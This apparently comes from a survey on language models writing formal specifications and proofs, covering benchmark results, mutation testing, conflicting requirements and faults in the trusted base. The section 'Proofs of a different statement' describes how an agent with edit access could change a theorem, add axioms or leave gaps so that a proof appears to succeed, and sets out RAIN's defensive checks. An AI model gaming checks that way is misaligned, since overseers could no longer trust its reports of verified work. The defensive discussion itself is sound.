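In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval tasks. Each model saw the task description and a reference solution. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the six, also wrote the proofs used to test every model's specifications. A specification passed if Gemini could prove in Rocq that it accepts all the correct input-output pairs, about 756 per task, and could not prove that it accepts any of ten wrong ones. Gemini's own specifications passed most often, on 28.05%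 of tasks, followed by GPT-5's on 15.24%. DeepSeek-V3.1's passed least often, on 1.22%.

These scores are hard to interpret, because a proof may fail only because the prover is too weak. The researchers also gave Gemini specifications that experts had written and reviewed. It could prove that these accept all the correct pairs for only 50 tasks (30.49%), hardly more than the 46 for which its own specifications passed. The test therefore can't show that Gemini writes much worse specifications than the experts do, although 22% of Gemini's didn't compile.

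Every generated specification that accepted all the correct pairs also passed the check on wrong ones. This result is more encouraging than VCG's 40.7%, perhaps because HumanEval tasks are easier than contest problems and the models had seen a solution. The check on wrong pairs was also lenient, since the prover attempted a proof only after judging that the specification accepts the pair. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

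Longer programs need contracts for many functions, and a weak contract on one can block the proof of another. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write contracts and loop invariants for C programs, then tests their strength by *mutation*. It makes small changes that alter the program's behaviour, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the verifier again. If the contracts still hold for the altered program, they are too weak to distinguish it from the original, and the model has to add a condition that does. This continues until the contracts rule out at least 75% of the altered programs or the system has made five attempts.

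With GPT-5, SpecSyn's contracts and invariants covered 75.9% of the conditions people had written for 50 C files, compared with 68.1% for OpenAI's Codex agent. Without the mutation step, SpecSyn's coverage fell to 63.3%. In a test closer to practical use, SpecSyn supported proofs of 1,022 of 1,421 target properties of open-source programs (72%), compared with 883 for Codex (62%) and 510 for PREGUSS (36%).

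People wrote some of those 1,421 targets from documentation and tests, and the rest came from earlier benchmarks, so the models didn't choose them. Their origin matters because SpecSyn derives its contracts from the program itself. If a function subtracts where it should add, a strong contract will accurately describe the subtraction and score well under mutation. The mutation score therefore measures how closely a specification fits the code, which is evidence of fidelity only if the code is correct.

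Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, test models that write both the specification and the code, using 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. The verifier checks the code against the model's specification, and a separate program compares that specification with a list of conditions that people have prepared. The comparison works in opposite directions for the two halves of a contract:

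- The model's precondition must not be stricter than the prepared one. If division should work for every non-zero divisor, a contract that covers only positive divisors fails.
- The model's postcondition must not be looser. If the output should be an ordered rearrangement, "ordered" alone fails.

A problem counts as solved only if the code is verified and the specification covers every prepared condition. Qian and colleagues conclude that the specifications models write remain a major bottleneck. They also warn that a more complete specification can lower the verification rate, because it leaves more to prove. Judging a system only on its verification rate therefore rewards weak specifications.

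### When the request itself is inconsistent

A specification can be strong and still misrepresent the request, and sometimes no specification could represent it. *FCP* gives the example of a shop that wants a function to calculate what a customer pays. Two of the shop's seven rules are that shipping is free for carts of $50 or more and that adding items to a cart must never lower the amount charged. Below $50, shipping costs $4.99. Adding a one-cent item to a $49.99 cart therefore lowers the charge from $54.98 to $50.00, so no program can obey all seven rules.

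Three versions of Claude noticed the conflict and resolved it in three ways:

- Haiku 5.5 charged $4.98 for shipping on the $50.00 cart, which keeps the total at $54.98 but breaks the free-shipping rule.
- Opus 5.5 reduced the fee just below the threshold. A $49.98 cart pays 2 cents for shipping and costs $50.00, so the fee is wrong.
- Sonnet 5.5 applied the shipping rules as written and let the total fall.

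Each model then wrote between 134 and 745 tests for its program, and each program passed its own tests. The tests mostly confirmed that the program followed the choices its own model had made. Up to 212 of Opus's 745 tests failed on the other models' programs.

The paper's Formal Context Protocol looks for such conflicts before any code exists. Language models working separately translate the request into formal rules, and each translation is called a *reading*. A solver then tries inputs at and around each number in the request, such as 4,999 and 5,000 cents, and checks whether any outputs would satisfy every rule. It found the shipping conflict within 65 seconds. The shop then had to decide which rule should have an exception at the threshold, whether the $50 is measured before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. If the exception is to the rule about adding items, the protocol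 certifies Sonnet's program on everything else.

Formal rules are often wrong even when they are well formed. Language models wrote 98 formal versions of requirements for four hardware designs. All were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. A system that relied on such rules certified 56 of 244 violations (23%), while the protocol certified none. In ten coding tasks that each contained a planted conflict, the models' programs violated the request in 33 places and passed their own tests every time. The protocol certified three of these violations.

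All three false certificates came from one task, a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The request didn't say whether the bonus counts towards the limit. Both readings included it, and so did all three programs. The bonus was not meant to count, so the programs wrongly refused a load of $495.01. Adding a reading written to exclude the bonus removed the three false certificates, but the paper introduced this step only after the failure appeared.

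Agreement was weak evidence throughout. In nine of the ten coding tasks, all three models resolved the conflict the same way, so comparing their programs would not have revealed it. Disagreement was much more informative. The two readings of the hardware requirements disagreed 45 times, and each time at least one was wrong.

The protocol is demanding for the user. Until the shop answers the question about shipping, only 9 of 27 requirement-program pairs receive a certificate. The protocol may also be unnecessary for short requests. When *FCP* tested it on programming problems that other researchers had made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, it produced a question backed by a solver result on 34 of the 53 problems it could review. The same model, told only to ask questions before coding, produced questions on about 56 of 60. The solver adds a concrete case that shows the user what the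 question is about.

Another remedy is to have the user confirm the formal specification. Astrogator does this for Ansible, a language for configuring servers, by expressing the user's intent in a formal language that resembles English. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. A database supplies technical details about the systems involved, so the user has less to write and read, but the database must also be correct.

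### Proofs of a different statement

A proof assistant checks whatever file it receives, so an agent that can edit the file can change what the proof establishes. Aria's harness guards against this while the agent works. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to the finished project. It runs Rocq itself and ignores the agent's report of success. It also rejects the proof if the theorem's statement differs from a copy saved beforehand, if any part is unfinished, or if the project contains new *axioms*, which are statements that Rocq accepts without proof.

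Searching for unfinished parts of a proof is useful even if the agent behaves well. RAIN's agent temporarily skips failing parts so that Rocq can report errors further on, and somebody has to check that no skipped part remains at the end. Protecting the definitions that the theorem uses is also sensible, because changing a definition changes what the theorem's statement means. Both Rocq and Lean can list every axiom that a finished theorem depends on.

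These checks take little work and don't stop capable agents from succeeding. Zhou and colleagues tested two agents running on GPT-5.4 on 100 theorems from public Rocq projects, and the agents produced acceptable proofs in 92.7% and 94.7% of attempts.

An assumption can also weaken a theorem without changing its conclusion. In one of the hardware designs in *FCP*, a sender adds items to a queue with limited space. Under the instructions, the sender must not add an item while the queue is full, and one model wrote this as an assumption about every run. Any rule about how the queue handles an item that arrives when the queue is full is then *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because the assumption excludes every run in which this happens.

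A verifier can detect this by searching for a run that satisfies the assumptions and in which the rule's situation occurs. If it proves that no such run exists, someone needs to review the rule. The designers should also make each assumption another component's obligation. Here, either someone proves that the sender never adds to a full queue, or the queue must handle the addition when it happens. Lemur and VERDICT likewise turn every assumption into something that must be proved.

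### Faults in the trusted base

A proof is about a mathematical model of a program, and the translation from source code to that model can be wrong. Binary search, for example, repeatedly computes the midpoint (low + high) ÷ 2 of the part of the array it still has to search. For ordinary whole numbers, the midpoint always lies between low and high. But Java's standard integers have only 32 bits, so 1,500,000,000 + 2,000,000,000 wraps round to −794,967,296, and the midpoint is negative. A proof that treated Java's integers as unlimited could be valid and the program would still fail. Verus avoids this mistake by modelling numbers of fixed size.

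Details of a language's library matter too. One program in *FCP* hides most digits of a card number and uses Python's `isdigit` function to recognise them. This function also accepts superscript digits, so the program can miscount and reveal half of the ordinary digits. A translation that recognised only 0 to 9 would have hidden the fault.

The protocol guards against translation errors by running the original program and its translation on the same inputs, about 1.36 million for the checkout function. If any result differs, it doesn't issue a proof. It also rejects code that it can't translate exactly, such as calculations with floating-point numbers. Even so, matching results on the tested inputs don't prove that the translation is correct for every input. A second solver confirmed all 1,528 proofs that it rechecked, which makes it less likely that a solver bug produced a false proof. But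 both solvers receive formulas from the same translator, so a translation error could affect both.

After the proof, a compiler turns the program into something a computer can run. Visible compiler failures do little harm. In the experiment with Opus 4.7, 209 of the 9,731 LiveCodeBench programs that Dafny accepted did not compile to Python, so nobody could have used them by mistake. A compiler that silently produces the wrong program is more dangerous. The best remedy is a verified compiler, though few languages have one. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source does. If the proof about the source uses CompCert's definition of C, the two proofs combine into one about the compiled program.

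The compiled program depends on the processor working as its manual describes and on the memory keeping its contents. No proof about the software can guarantee either. Engineers reduce the risk with error-correcting memory or with several computers that check one another. For a plan, the trusted base also includes the world model.

### Who checks the specification?

Most of these remedies compare the specification with something else, such as test examples, a second reading or a list of conditions. Those can also be wrong, and checking them requires another standard that could itself be wrong. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) calls this problem "trust recursion" and argues that the value of any check depends on where its criterion comes from.

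An accurate checker doesn't help when it checks the wrong thing, as a small test of Yin's own system for solving mathematics problems shows. A language model split each problem into parts and stated what to check, and an ordinary program did the checking. The program gave the right verdict in all 42 of its own test cases, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem or condition. The complete system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 each time. The model's perfect score left no room for the system to improve on it.

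In one case the model answered 2 when the solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the equation confirmed that it was a solution, but substitution only tests the answers it is given. Comparing the answer with the complete set of solutions would have revealed the missing 0. The checker was accurate, but someone had to realise that "every answer is a solution" is a weaker condition than "these are all the solutions".

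According to Yin, the regress can end at the kernel of a proof assistant, at a definition, or at an agreed standard like those for units of measurement. Another language model doesn't end it, because it may share the first one's errors. The results in *FCP* on identical choices support this. But a kernel only checks whether a proof follows the rules. When the question is what a user wants, the regress has to end with the user or someone entitled to decide for them. In the checkout example, the shop itself had no answer until someone asked.

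The usual reply to the regress is that a person can review the specification, and that this is much less work than reviewing the code. One HumanEval task is to sort only the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others in place. The specification that Yang and colleagues give for it has three conditions:

- the output is a rearrangement of the input;
- the items at all other positions are unchanged;
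- the items at positions divisible by three are in order.

A reviewer can judge these conditions without knowing which sorting algorithm the program uses and without reading the proof, which in seL4 is far longer than the code. Loop invariants and the contracts of internal functions don't need review either, because part of the proof fails if one of them is wrong. A person has to read only the contract of the function that users call and any assumptions that remain unproved. The review also stays valid when someone replaces the code. In the checkout case, three answers from the shop would apply to all three programs and to any written later.

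But the evidence for the reply is mixed. Sosso and colleagues found that about half of CLEVER's reference specifications were arguably wrong, although they were short, written by people and published for others to use. Experts needed several person-weeks to write and cross-check the Rocq specifications for HumanEval, whose programs are mostly a few lines long. Writing a specification takes longer than reviewing one, but this still suggests that formal conditions are not easy to get right. An automated version of the Formal Context Protocol produced 24 questions about the gift card and 13 open items about a function that reads durations such as "2h". None of these studies compares reviewing a specification with reviewing the code, either by how long people take or by how many faults they miss.

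The reply is most plausible when a program's purpose is much simpler than its method, as with sorting or with a database that must show clients their own earlier writes. It is weaker for a checkout function, where nearly every line of code corresponds to a business rule and the specification may be almost as long as the program. A reviewer of such a function will probably do better with concrete cases than with formulas. For example, a shop owner who can't read formal logic can still say whether a $50.00 cart should cost less than a $49.99 one.
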